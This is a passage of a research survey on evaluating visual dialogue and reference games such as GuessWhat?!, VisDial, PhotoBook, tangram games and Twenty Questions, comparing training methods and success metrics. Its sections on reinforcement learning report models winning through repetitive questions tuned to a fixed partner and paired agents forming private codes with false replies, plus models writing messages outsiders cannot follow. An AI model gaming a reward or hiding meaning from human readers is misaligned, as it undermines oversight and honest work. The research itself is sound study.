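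Given these results, a high score on the standard version is weak evidence that a model uses the image. A model can do well by matching words to the category labels and coordinates in the list, and it needs the image only for questions about colour, shape and other visible details. Withholding the categories would make the guessing task a better test, though the boxes would still give the model every candidate's location.

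Later work has mostly kept the labels. *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations* (2021) reports error rates of 28.2% for guessing from human dialogues and 17.8% for answering, compared with the original 38.7% and 21.5%. The best model in *Divide-and-Conquer* (Cai, Han and Wang, 2025) won 66.0% of whole games on new photographs, and its guesser still received each object's category and position.

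Cai and colleagues also had GPT-4-vision-preview, an OpenAI model from 2023, play all three roles. It won 48.1% of its games, or 51.3% when prompted to halve the candidates. They suggest it was weak at spatial reasoning. But the smaller models had been trained on tens of thousands of GuessWhat?! games, while GPT-4 had only a prompt, so this training may partly explain the gap.

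## Does winning a visual guessing game show good questioning?

De Vries and colleagues trained their questioner to imitate people's questions, useful or not. Later researchers rewarded the questioner for winning instead. Success rates rose, but some of the winning models asked the same question over and over.

### Rewarding a correct guess

*End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* treats GuessWhat?! as a decision process, in which a model takes a series of actions and gets a reward that depends on them. In each action, the questioner chooses the next word from a vocabulary of nearly 5,000. When it chooses a question mark, the answering model replies. When it chooses a stop marker or runs out of questions, the guesser picks an object. The reward is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it isn't.

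Training starts from the supervised models, because a questioner that chose words at random would hardly ever write a usable question. The answering model and the guesser then stay fixed while the questioner plays games of up to eight questions. After each batch of games, its weights change in proportion to

(r − b) ∇ log p(w | I, D)

added up over every word w it wrote. Here r is the reward, b is a prediction of the reward, I is the photograph and D is the dialogue up to that word. The gradient ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make the word more probable. Suppose the prediction is 0.4. A win then makes every word in that game more probable, with a strength of 0.6, and a loss makes every word less probable, with a strength of 0.4. The rule doesn't separate the questions that helped from those that didn't, so a wasted question in a won game gets full credit.

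The paper gives success as a percentage of the human rate of 84.4%. Its headline figures of 45.0% and 62.0% therefore mean that the questioner won about 38% of games on new photographs before this training and 52% after it. The gain depends on how the questioner picks its words:

| Games won on new photographs (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words drawn at random by probability | 38.0 | 52.3 |
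| Most probable word each time | 39.6 | 48.5 |
| Beam search for the most probable question | 44.7 | 44.9 |

Compared with the best result before reinforcement learning, the improvement is just under 8 points rather than 14.

Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) report in *Beyond task success* that the GuessWhat?! team later lowered the reported success rate of its supervised questioner from 46.8% (a 53.2% error rate in the original results) to 40.8%, and raised its reinforcement learning result to between 56.5% and 58.4%. Shekhar and colleagues got about 56% when they ran the code themselves.

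Reinforcement learning also narrowed the questions. On the test photographs, the questioner's vocabulary fell from 2,893 different words to 1,194. It then mostly asked about object categories and simple positions ("Is it left?"), which the answering model can answer from its category label and coordinates. It learned to stop after 4.1 questions on average, although extra questions were not penalized, probably because noisy ones made the guesser less accurate.

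### More words and better guessers

A word that the questioner never tries can never earn a reward, so training tends to settle on a few simple phrases. Zhao and Tresp (2018), in *Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog via Tempered Policy Gradient*, tried to prevent this by changing the probabilities from which the questioner draws its words during training. If f(n) is the probability of word n, the new probability is

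f(n)^(1/τ) / Σ f(m)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. With three words at 80%, 15% and 5%, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to about 67%, 22% and 11%, so the questioner tries the rarest word twice as often.

Their system won 48.8% of games after supervised training and 69.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A constant temperature of 1.5 made almost no difference (69.8%). Training on words drawn at two temperatures at once raised success to 73.9% but took more computation. The best version, at 74.3%, raised the temperature whenever the questioner was about to use a word it had already used often.

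About six points of the 69.7% success rate came from the guesser. Zhao and Tresp gave it a memory that stores each question and answer separately, then also trained it on the game's reward. The questioner trained alongside the new guesser, so its questions may have changed too, but success in GuessWhat?! clearly doesn't measure questioning alone. In one game that the best version won, the target was a truck. The questioner asked twice, in nearly the same words, whether it was in the middle of the photo, and once whether it was on the right, and got a "yes" each time.

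Success rates kept rising. *Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2020) reports 71.3% on new photographs. *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) reports 83.3%, which it describes as approaching the human rate of 84.4%. But the 83.3% is for new targets in photographs from the training set, and people won 91% of the games they finished.

### Repeating questions and still winning

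Shekhar and colleagues compared the reinforcement learning model with their own model, GDSE, which had a similar success rate. In GDSE, the question writer and the guesser share one network that summarises the photograph and the dialogue.

GDSE first trains on human games and then moves to a stage called cooperative learning. In this stage it plays new games with the answering model, and the guesser and the shared network learn from the results. The question writer is never rewarded for winning. It trains on human questions again every fifth pass through the data, which keeps its language closer to the English people use.

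The table covers games of eight questions on the test photographs. "Different questions" is the number of distinct questions as a share of all questions asked.

| (%) | Games won | Games with a repeated question | Different questions | Questions about location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original supervised model | 40.7 | 93.5 | 1.6 | 47.3 |
| GDSE, supervised | 49.7 | 55.8 | 13.6 | 37.1 |
| GDSE, cooperative | 58.4 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 38.5 |
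| Reinforcement learning | 56.3 | 96.5 | 1.0 | 74.8 |
| People | – | – | 47.9 | 40.0 |

The cooperative and reinforcement learning models' success rates differ by only two points, but the cooperative model repeated a question word for word in about half of its games and the reinforcement learning model did so in nearly all of them. A repeated question can give new information only if the answerer is inconsistent. In one game, the reinforcement learning model established that the target was a doughnut and not on the left, then asked five times whether it was at the top, and lost.

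The models may have repeated questions partly because they had to ask eight, whereas people could stop when they were ready. The reinforcement learning model won 56.2% of games with five questions and 56.3% with eight, so the last three questions barely helped. They helped the cooperative model more, raising its win rate from 53.7% to 58.4%.

The reinforcement learning model's narrow range of questions also suits the model that answers them. Only 0.1% of its questions were about colour, compared with 15.5% of people's. The answering model receives the target's position but not its colour, so it makes sense to avoid asking it about colour. The same strategy would work poorly with a person, who can see the target's colour.

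### Would better language win more games?

Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, asked whether success and language quality come apart in other games too. They combined five measures into one score, linguistic divergence:

- the share of the words available in training that the model uses
- how many content words its dialogue shares with the human dialogue for the same game
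- how much the questions within a dialogue overlap in wording
- the share of games with a question repeated word for word
- how evenly the model spreads its use of words (entropy)

Divergence is the average of the measures, each scaled so that human dialogues score 0. On GuessWhat?!, the cooperative model won 59.1% of games with a divergence of 0.36. The reinforcement learning model won 56.3% with a divergence of 0.67, while the supervised GDSE won 48.2% with 0.46. People repeated a question in only 0.8% of games. Across models for three games (GuessWhat?!, an image-guessing game, and a text-only game about finding a mutual friend), the correlation between success and divergence was below 0.15.

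In all three games, success also peaked early in training, while the models' language kept getting closer to people's. Researchers usually keep the version of a model with the highest success, so they tend to discard later versions with more humanlike language.

If a model's language improves but its success rate does not, the quality of the language may not matter for winning. Testoni and Bernardi tested this by giving GDSE's guesser different dialogues. It found 52.1% of targets from the model's own dialogues and 60.6% from human ones. With human questions and the answering model's replies, accuracy was only 2.5 points lower than with fully human dialogues, so most of the advantage came from the questions. Some of the advantage may reflect familiarity, though, because the guesser was trained on human dialogues.

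Rare words may be part of the difference. More than half of the words in the GuessWhat?! vocabulary occur fewer than 15 times in the training games, and models hardly use these words. In the 10% of test games where a person used such a word, GDSE's accuracy with its own questions was 45.0%, compared with 53.3% overall. But these games were also harder. People needed an average of 7.8 questions, compared with 4.7 in the rest, and longer games tend to have more distractors.

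A plain question can even work better for a particular guesser. In a picture of sandwiches, a person asked whether the target had an orange toothpick in it, and the guesser chose wrongly after reading that dialogue. When the model asked "Is it on the right?" instead, the guesser chose correctly. Linguistic divergence would still penalize the model's narrower vocabulary, because it measures how closely the questions resemble people's, not how useful they are.

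### What the questioner knows about the target

*CompGuessWhat?!*, by Suglia and colleagues, adds two tests to the measure of success at the game. It uses 65,700 of the human dialogues, about 41% of the original collection, for which the researchers could find detailed object descriptions.

The first addition is attribute prediction. If a model wins a game in which the target is a microwave, its internal summary of the dialogue should represent that the target is an appliance. The researchers freeze the model and train a simple classifier to predict the target's attributes from that summary. Some attributes hold for the whole category, such as what people use the object for, while others depend on the picture, such as the object's colour and position. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes that the classifier finds.

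The second is playing the game on photographs whose target objects belong to categories absent from the training games. "Mixed" scenes also contain at least one object from a familiar category, while "new" scenes contain none.

| | Games won (%) | Attribute F1 | Won, mixed scenes (%) | Won, new scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| Original supervised model | 41.5 | 48.5 | 31.3 | 28.4 |
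| Reinforcement learning | 53.5 | 47.2 | 43.9 | 38.7 |
| GDSE, supervised | 49.1 | 60.1 | 29.8 | 22.3 |
| GDSE, cooperative | 59.8 | 59.8 | 43.4 | 29.8 |

Training for success raised win rates by 11 or 12 points but didn't improve the attribute scores. Pictures didn't help much with attributes either, since the part of GDSE that reads only the dialogue scored 57.5, less than three points below the full supervised model. A low attribute score doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because a simple classifier may fail to extract it. A questioner also doesn't need to represent attributes such as what a microwave is used for if asking whether the object is "on the left" is enough to win.

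The cooperative model has the best win rate on ordinary games and the most human-like questions, but the repetitive reinforcement learning model beat it by nine points on new scenes with unfamiliar objects. Suglia and colleagues found that about 70% of the questions from the original family of models were about location in these games, against 20% for GDSE. The answering model has an object's coordinates even when it has no useful label for the object, so it can still answer questions about location. In one lost game where the target was a crocodile, it answered that the target wasn't an animal, and answered "Is it a person?" first with "no" and then with "yes".

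The best results on unseen categories are the 43.9% and 38.7% in the table. The paper's abstract gives 50.06% as the best accuracy on unseen categories, but that is the best overall score, an average across all three tests.

Suglia and colleagues later replaced the category labels with representations of each object that the guesser learned from the image. Given human dialogues, this guesser found 58.9% of targets, recovering about three quarters of the accuracy that GDSE lost without labels.

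### Guessing a whole picture

In reinforcement learning on GuessWhat?!, the answerer stays fixed. Das and colleagues instead trained both players, using a game built on Visual Dialog, a task in which a model answers a series of questions about an image. The task's dataset, VisDial, contains chats between pairs of Mechanical Turk workers. One worker, given only a one-sentence caption, asked ten questions about a picture that the other could see.

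Models usually learn from these chats one answer at a time. The model gets the human conversation so far and produces a reply, but the next round continues from the person's reply, so the model's own replies never affect later rounds. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* turns the task into a game in which they do. The questioner reads the caption, asks questions, and after each answer predicts a list of numbers that should match an image network's description of the hidden picture. At the end, it ranks a line-up of pictures by how close they are to its prediction.

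Both players get the same reward after each round t:

reward = distance(prediction at t − 1, true picture) − distance(prediction at t, true picture)

Each exchange earns a positive reward if it brings the prediction closer and a negative one if it misleads the questioner. This gives more precise feedback than a single win or loss at the end. The pair ranked the right picture about 1,000th out of roughly 10,000 after supervised training, and about 500th after reinforcement learning. Das and colleagues observed that the questioner had shifted to questions the answerer was good at answering.

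But the conversation may have contributed little. Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, rebuilt the supervised pair and replaced one kind of input at a time with noise. They measured the average share of pictures that ranked below the right one, for which chance is 50%:

| Replaced with noise | Score after ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.6 |
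| The answerer's view of the image | 92.2 |
| Answers | 91.7 |
| Questions | 89.6 |
| Caption | 52.5 |

With everything intact, the score was 93.1% after the first round and 92.6% after the tenth, so nine more questions didn't help. The score came almost entirely from the caption. One percentage point is 400 places in a line-up of 40,000 pictures, so this scale hides small gains. Mironenco and colleagues also didn't test the version with reinforcement learning. Still, Testoni and Bernardi found the same lack of improvement in a later supervised model, while GDSE's accuracy on GuessWhat?! rose with every question.

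### A person asks the questions

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the gain from self-play carries over to people. In its game, GuessWhich, a person reads a caption, sees a set of similar pictures, and asks the model nine questions about the secret one. The person then clicks on pictures until they find it. Workers played 280 games with the supervised model and 280 with the one trained by reinforcement learning.

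People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the supervised answerer and 7.19 with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They also rated the two about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that better results when models play with each other don't seem to predict better results with people.

Their own comparison with model questioners suggests a narrower conclusion:

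| Average guesses needed | Supervised answerer | Reinforcement learning answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised questioner | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement learning questioner | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Changing the answerer made little difference even when both players were models. Most of the gain came from the improved questioner, but people took that role in the study. The study therefore showed that the new answerer was no better for people, but did not test whether the improved questioner would be. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested testing this by having the model ask and a person answer.

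The test also had limited room to detect a difference, since people did only about 25% better than random guessing. Models did better than people with the same answerer. One possible reason is that people believed its answers. A single wrong answer could lead a person to pick the wrong picture, but it would hardly affect a questioner that relies on the caption, as Mironenco and colleagues' did.

### How a private code can win

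When both players learn from a shared reward, they can also improve by agreeing on a code. Take the eight mugs again, and suppose a questioner and an answerer train together from scratch, with three yes-or-no replies per game:

1. The questioner asks "Is it a mug?" three times. The answerer, still replying at random, says "yes, no, no". The target is the small blue mug with its handle on the left, and the questioner happens to guess it.
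2. The reward makes those replies more probable for that mug, and that guess more probable after those replies.
3. Other mugs become linked to other patterns in the same way. If two mugs share a pattern, the pair loses some of those games, so training pushes them apart.
4. Three replies have eight possible patterns, one for each mug. The pair now wins every game.

The questions carry no information, and half of the replies in the eight patterns are false. A person who took over as answerer would truthfully answer "yes" to all three questions, so the questioner would pick the same mug every time. Using English words doesn't prevent this, because the reward depends only on the guess.

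In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) observed such codes in an artificial world of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner had two rounds to find out two of an object's properties, such as its colour and shape. The players used symbols that had no meaning at the start.

When each player had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent two symbols that together identified the whole object. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both stood for a filled red triangle. The two players succeeded almost every time on training objects but only 25.6% of the time on new ones, because they had no agreed code for them.

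Next, Kottur and colleagues allowed the questioner three symbols, one for each kind of property, and the answerer 12, one for each value. The players still didn't use them that way. The questioner used its first symbol to show which two properties it wanted, and the answerer's two symbols meant something only in combination. The players developed a readable language when the researchers cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that a symbol couldn't change meaning from one round to the next. X then meant colour, Y shape and Z style, and the reply "1" to a colour question always meant blue.

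These are extreme conditions. Das and colleagues first trained their players on human conversations, and GuessWhich workers found both answerers equally fluent, so there is no sign that the answerer had drifted into a code. In GuessWhat?!, a fixed answerer can't develop a code with the guesser. But a guesser trained on its replies can still learn what the answerer's mistakes usually mean, which would raise success only with that answerer.

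### Why researchers still count wins

Success is the only automatic measure here that depends directly on the purpose of the game, which is why De Vries and colleagues proposed it. Scoring questions by their similarity to human ones would penalise a useful question that nobody asked, and a questioner could match human vocabulary perfectly without ever finding the target. Linguistic divergence has this weakness too, and Testoni and Bernardi say that it captures only surface features and still needs comparison with human judgements.

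The more practical response has been to keep success as the goal and change the training. Cooperative GDSE, which returns to human questions every few training passes, worked best of the methods here. It won slightly more games than the reinforcement learning model and repeated itself far less. Shekhar and colleagues also cite earlier work that reduced repetition by using a separate component to decide when to stop asking.

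Penalising similarity directly has been less effective. Testoni and Bernardi tested a questioner for the image game that was penalised during training for asking questions similar to the previous one. It still repeated a question in 93.0% of games after supervised training and 81.2% after reinforcement learning. ReCap, a model without that penalty, did so in 55.4%. Penalising similarity between consecutive questions doesn't stop a model from repeating a question two turns later.

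## What do games of repeated reference measure?

In a game of repeated reference, two players describe the same things to each other round after round. Researchers measure whether, over the rounds, the players choose correctly more often, use fewer words and settle on the same names. A game of GuessWhat?!, by contrast, ends with one guess, and nothing in it helps the players with the next game.

### From a long description to a name

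The method comes from psychology. Krauss and Weinheimer observed in 1964 that a figure first described as "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" could end up being called just "martini". In 1986 Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs gave eight pairs of people 12 tangrams, which have no ordinary names. One player described the figures and the other had to put them in the same order.

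*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed an online version with 83 pairs. In each of six rounds, the speaker described the 12 tangrams one at a time, the listener clicked on one, and both then saw whether the choice was right. The two players could chat as much as they liked.

In the first round, listeners chose wrongly a little over 20% of the time, and 75% of them sent at least one message, often a question. By the last round, most pairs made almost no mistakes, and only 4% of listeners sent any messages.

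Meanwhile, the descriptions got shorter. Speakers dropped 91% of words like "the" and "a" but only 59% of nouns. Words that disappeared together tended to belong to the same phrase, so speakers were leaving out whole details rather than random words. They were more likely to keep a word they had first used for only one figure, such as "rabbit", than one they had used for several.

Practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. Speakers shortened a description more if the listener had found that figure in the previous round, and in earlier experiments the short names didn't carry over to a new listener. Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement between partners about how to refer to something a conceptual pact.

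Repetition also changes how much a speaker needs to say to follow Grice's advice to say enough and no more. "Martini" would be a poor referring expression for a stranger, but it is all a partner needs in round six. A standard REC test can't measure this change, because it presents each expression without any earlier rounds.

### When the players see different things

Tangram players see the same figures. In two datasets from 2019, the players had different views, so they also had to work out what their views had in common.

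*The PhotoBook Dataset* (Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2019) presents PhotoBook, a game in which two players each see six similar photographs, some of which are also on the other player's screen. The players chat to label each of their three highlighted photographs "common" or "different". The photographs reappear over five rounds. Across 2,506 games, players got an average of 28.6 of the 30 labels right. The first round took almost three minutes and the last about half that.

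Unlike in GuessWhat?!, neither player knows the right answers at the start, and both can describe, ask and correct. Because photographs reappear, the game also tests whether a player can use an earlier description. One pair first described a boy in a teal shirt holding a bear in a red shirt, and two mentions later called him "Teal shirt boy".

Haber and colleagues tested how much earlier descriptions help a simple model identify the photographs under discussion in part of a dialogue. Its F1 score was 64.9 without the earlier descriptions and 65.4 with them. The gain is small partly because many descriptions make sense on their own. Earlier descriptions helped more with names like "strange", which one pair used for a photograph of a strange bike. A good average score on PhotoBook therefore doesn't show that a model uses what the players agreed on earlier.

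OneCommon replaces photographs with dots. In Udagawa and Aizawa's *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (2019), each player sees seven dots of different sizes and shades of grey, four, five or six of which the other player also sees. They win if they select the same dot. "The darkest dot" would always work if their views were identical, but the darkest dot on one screen may be missing from the other.

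OneCommon tests whether players can notice and repair a misunderstanding about what they both see. GuessWhat?! players don't need this ability because they both see the same photograph. People won 87% of games with six shared dots, 77% with five and 66% with four. Two players choosing at random would pick the same dot 8% to 12% of the time. Each game has only one selection, though, so OneCommon tests how players reach an agreement but not whether they reuse it.

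### Do models shorten their descriptions?

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models as speakers: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and the open models IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5. Each model described each of four similar photographs six times, with GPT-4 as the listener. When the prompt contained only the rules of the game, none of the models became more concise. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude used more words as the game went on, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated themselves.

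Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more explicit. When they added Grice's advice about quantity, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept changing the wording, so the listener had something new to interpret each time. Telling the models directly to use fewer words led to much the same problem. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude behaved roughly like people only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages. GPT-4 did better as a listener, and its accuracy rose over the rounds much as people's does, without such help.

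Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, tested models on PhotoBook in self-play. Each model played 50 games, shortened to three rounds and 18 labels per game. Random labels would score 9 on average.

| Players | Correct labels (of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
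| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People wrote about five words per turn and GPT-4.1 about 55. A long message can cover every photograph at once, but it leaves the partner little chance to interrupt or correct. GPT-4.1's score also overstates its ability, because it often copied its partner's labels, which works only when both players happen to have the same correct answers.

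### People and models together

In self-play, both players are copies of one model. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) also paired GPT-5 with people. Each pair described 10 tangrams five times, swapping roles after every description. The speaker sent one message and the listener chose one of the 10 figures, so a random choice would be right 10% of the time.

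| Pair | Accuracy, first round (%) | Accuracy, last round (%) | Words, first round | Words, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81 | 93 | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56 | 99 | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54 | about 70 | – | about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started badly and ended up more accurate than people, but hardly shortened their descriptions. The mixed pairs did worst. This may be partly because people mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 usually listed triangles and their positions.

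Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to keep its messages short. Its descriptions became about as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human, compared with 12% for the original version. Mixed pairs were still less accurate than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a similar way of interpreting the figures, which two copies of a model have from the start. A simpler reason may also be that the new prompt favoured names that suit GPT-5, since they had refined it by watching two copies of GPT-5 play together.

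Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, got a different result for pairs of models. They used 12 baskets instead of tangrams, allowed free conversation, and kept the same speaker for all four rounds. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people, but fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2 models. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy dropped by about 15 points per round.

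Not all of these errors were failures of reference. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which loses points even if every description is good. It also played with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, its accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, though Zeng and colleagues ran each of these settings at most twice.

They also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy ended at 50%, and with Claude Opus 4.5 it ended at 8% or 63%, depending on which model described the baskets. These samples are also tiny, but the results fit Jones and colleagues' explanation, since even two AI systems did worse when they were different models.

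### Why the two experiments disagreed

Researchers from both teams then collaborated to find out why one team had seen models improve and the other had seen them get worse. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games with pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 and two styles of prompt. The implicit prompt asked for informative but concise messages, while the explicit prompt told the speaker to keep track of its descriptions and shorten them.

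With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710. The explicit prompt cut these totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5 pairs' descriptions shrank from about five words per basket to fewer than three, in phrases like "rect picnic", and their accuracy was still 97.5%. GPT-5.2 pairs ended at 92.5% accuracy, perhaps because some of their short names fitted more than one basket.

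The models can therefore produce short, stable names, but they don't infer from a general request for concision that they should. The two prompts also differed in output format and in their instructions for interaction, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole difference in results.

The prompt probably doesn't explain the falling accuracy in the first basket experiment, because accuracy stayed high here with both prompts. Memory is a more likely explanation, since the models in the first experiment could reread earlier conversations but not see the pictures that went with them, and here they could do both. This is still a guess, because the researchers didn't test the pictures separately. The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

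### Have the partners agreed, or do they just talk alike?

Two players can use the same words without having agreed on them, since anyone describing a green triangle will probably say "green" and "triangle". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* checks for this with fake pairs, each made by combining one round from each of two real pairs describing the same tangram at about the same stage of the game. If shared wording comes from an agreement between partners, the fake pairs should have less of it than the real ones.

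People's wording depended on their partner. About one in five turns in real human pairs contained wording that both partners used, but this was rare in fake pairs. For GPT-5, the average share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in fake ones. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 succeeds without forming conceptual pacts.

This measure could hardly have given any other result for GPT-5, though. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost every one was bound to contain something the other player had also said. When the researchers counted how often shared wording appeared, real GPT-5 pairs scored somewhat higher than fake ones in the middle rounds. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to form a pact. A session ended as soon as a speaker revealed the target's label, so each figure appeared only 1.7 times per session, compared with 3.9 for people.

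In Jones and colleagues' game, two copies of GPT-5 went from 56% to 99% accuracy, so the model must have used the earlier rounds somehow. The speaker may have repeated its long description, and the listener may have looked up which figure had gone with those words before. That is a sensible use of memory, but the listener would barely need to look at the figure. Accuracy and shared wording would both rise, as they do when people agree on a name, and only the length of the messages would distinguish the two cases.

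### Rewarding short messages

People have a reason to be brief, because talking takes effort. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, gave a model a similar reason through training. They started from Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, and had it play games with four pictures against a listener model:

1. The speaker writes four descriptions of the target.
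2. The listener guesses from each one.
3. Training favours the shortest description that worked over every description that was longer or failed.

A listener with no history needs details, while one that has seen the target before can identify it from a word or two. The shortest description that works therefore gets shorter as the game goes on, even though this rule doesn't require the speaker to get briefer.

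Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as listeners. The trained model's messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while success rose by 16%. They became 29% shorter with tangrams, and success rose by 27%. Rewarding success alone made the messages 7% longer over the game, and rewarding brevity alone made them less successful. So a model can form conventions with people, at least when it does all the describing.

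A model can also use a code from the first message. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues asked models to invent a concise language for a set of 10 pictures before describing one of them. On pictures of flags, with descriptions about 10 characters long, GPT-4o pairs found the target 89% of the time using the invented language and 79% using ordinary English. The models were not trained together, unlike those that Kottur and colleagues observed using private codes.

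A listener that didn't know about the invented language scored 10 to 15 points lower on the flags and 30 to 40 points lower on artificial scenes of simple shapes. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models could make their messages hard for outsiders to follow when asked to. These games measure how well models compress a description, but not whether they adapt to a partner, because no target is repeated.

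### A program as referee

A model can lose a dialogue game because it misunderstands a picture or because it ignores the rules. In 2023 Chalamalasetti and colleagues introduced clembench, a framework for testing chat models with many dialogue games, and a 2025 extension added games with pictures. A program called the GameMaster gives the players their instructions, passes on their messages and checks that each message follows the rules. The game stops if a player breaks a rule, so researchers can count broken rules separately from poor play.

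Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026) built *The Image Reconstruction Game* on this framework. A describer sees a picture and tells an image generator how to draw it. The describer then compares the drawing with the original and asks for corrections, for up to 10 turns. It must put each message between two fixed tags, or reply "DONE" when it has no more corrections. The target stays the same throughout, and each drawing shows how the generator has interpreted the messages so far.

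They tested two describers, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, on 140 pictures ranging from graphs to photographs. The two generators were Google's Gemini 3.1 model and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. With GPT-5.2 as describer, the drawings scored about one point higher on a 10-point similarity scale. Qwen usually stopped after the first drawing. Corrections tended to help with Gemini. With GPT-Image-1.5, they had little effect on average, and about a third of GPT-5.2's games ended with a worse drawing than they began with.

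Improvement within a game can be misleading. When Hakimov and colleagues cut GPT-5.2's messages from 200 tokens to 10 (a token is a word or part of one), the drawings improved more visibly from first to last because the first left more to fix, but the final ones were worse. The same caution applies when comparing the GPT-5 pairs, which rose from 56% to 99%, with people, who started at 81% and had less room to improve.

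Judging the drawings is harder than checking whether a player clicked on the right tangram. Hakimov and colleagues call even their best automatic judge, GPT-5.2, unreliable because its ratings correlated at only 0.56 with people's. But the three human judges' ratings correlated with one another at an average of 0.48, so much of the disagreement may come from the task. GPT-5.2 was also rating drawings it had helped to make. All the automatic judges gave higher ratings than people did, so their scores are better for ranking pairs of models than for measuring how faithful a drawing is.

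## How does Twenty Questions test a language model?

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something, and the other has 20 yes-or-no questions to find out what it is. The game uses no images, so a language model can't lose by misreading one. It therefore tests questioning and knowledge without vision.

### Narrowing the field or testing one idea

Mosher and Hornsby wrote about the game in *On Asking Questions* (1966), a chapter in a book on how children's thinking develops. According to the summary of this line of research in *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), children start by testing single hypotheses and later learn to ask questions that narrow down the possibilities. On the mug table, asking about one particular mug tests a single hypothesis, while "Is it red?" narrows down the possibilities.

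Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues call the two kinds of question hypothesis-seeking and constraint-seeking in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). Good players use both. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of dialogue tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a game in which a person found "football" in seven questions. Five were constraint-seeking (does it belong indoors, is it for sports, is it a ball, do you throw it, do you bounce it) and two were hypothesis-seeking, guessing "baseball" and then "football". When only two candidates are left, guessing one splits them as evenly as any other question and may win at once.

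Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues used Twenty Questions to test ChatGPT in *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (2023). The same year, Zhang and colleagues published the Entity-Deduction Arena, which tests several models on a larger scale.

### Candidates the model has to think of

A GuessWhat?! guesser picks from a list of at most 20 objects, whereas in Twenty Questions the candidates come from the model's own knowledge. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, so perfect questions could single out one thing among a million. But a model can split the candidates well only if it has some idea what they are.

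Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which objects GPT-4 was considering by asking for its five best guesses before each question, in a separate prompt that didn't affect the game. In one game the target was a guitar. After ten questions, GPT-4's guesses were a deck of cards, a book, a paintbrush, a puzzle and dice. It then asked whether the object was associated with music, was told "yes", and replaced the whole list with musical items. Guitar first appeared on the list after two more questions, and GPT-4 won with question 15. Its question about music tested a possibility outside its five listed guesses, though the separate prompt may not show what GPT-4 was considering.

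GPT-4 never recovered in this way when the target was a yoga mat. In all five games, it asked whether the object was made of plastic and was told "yes". In the game where the researchers tracked its guesses, it then considered only objects made entirely of plastic.

Knowing the target's category can matter more than the choice of model. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models with and without this information. GPT-4o-mini found 93% of fruits when it knew the category and 20% when it didn't. For landmarks, its success fell from 93% to 13%. It found nearly all the animals either way, probably because models tend to open by asking whether the thing is alive. The rules made success easier, since the model also guessed after every question and the game ended as soon as a guess was right.

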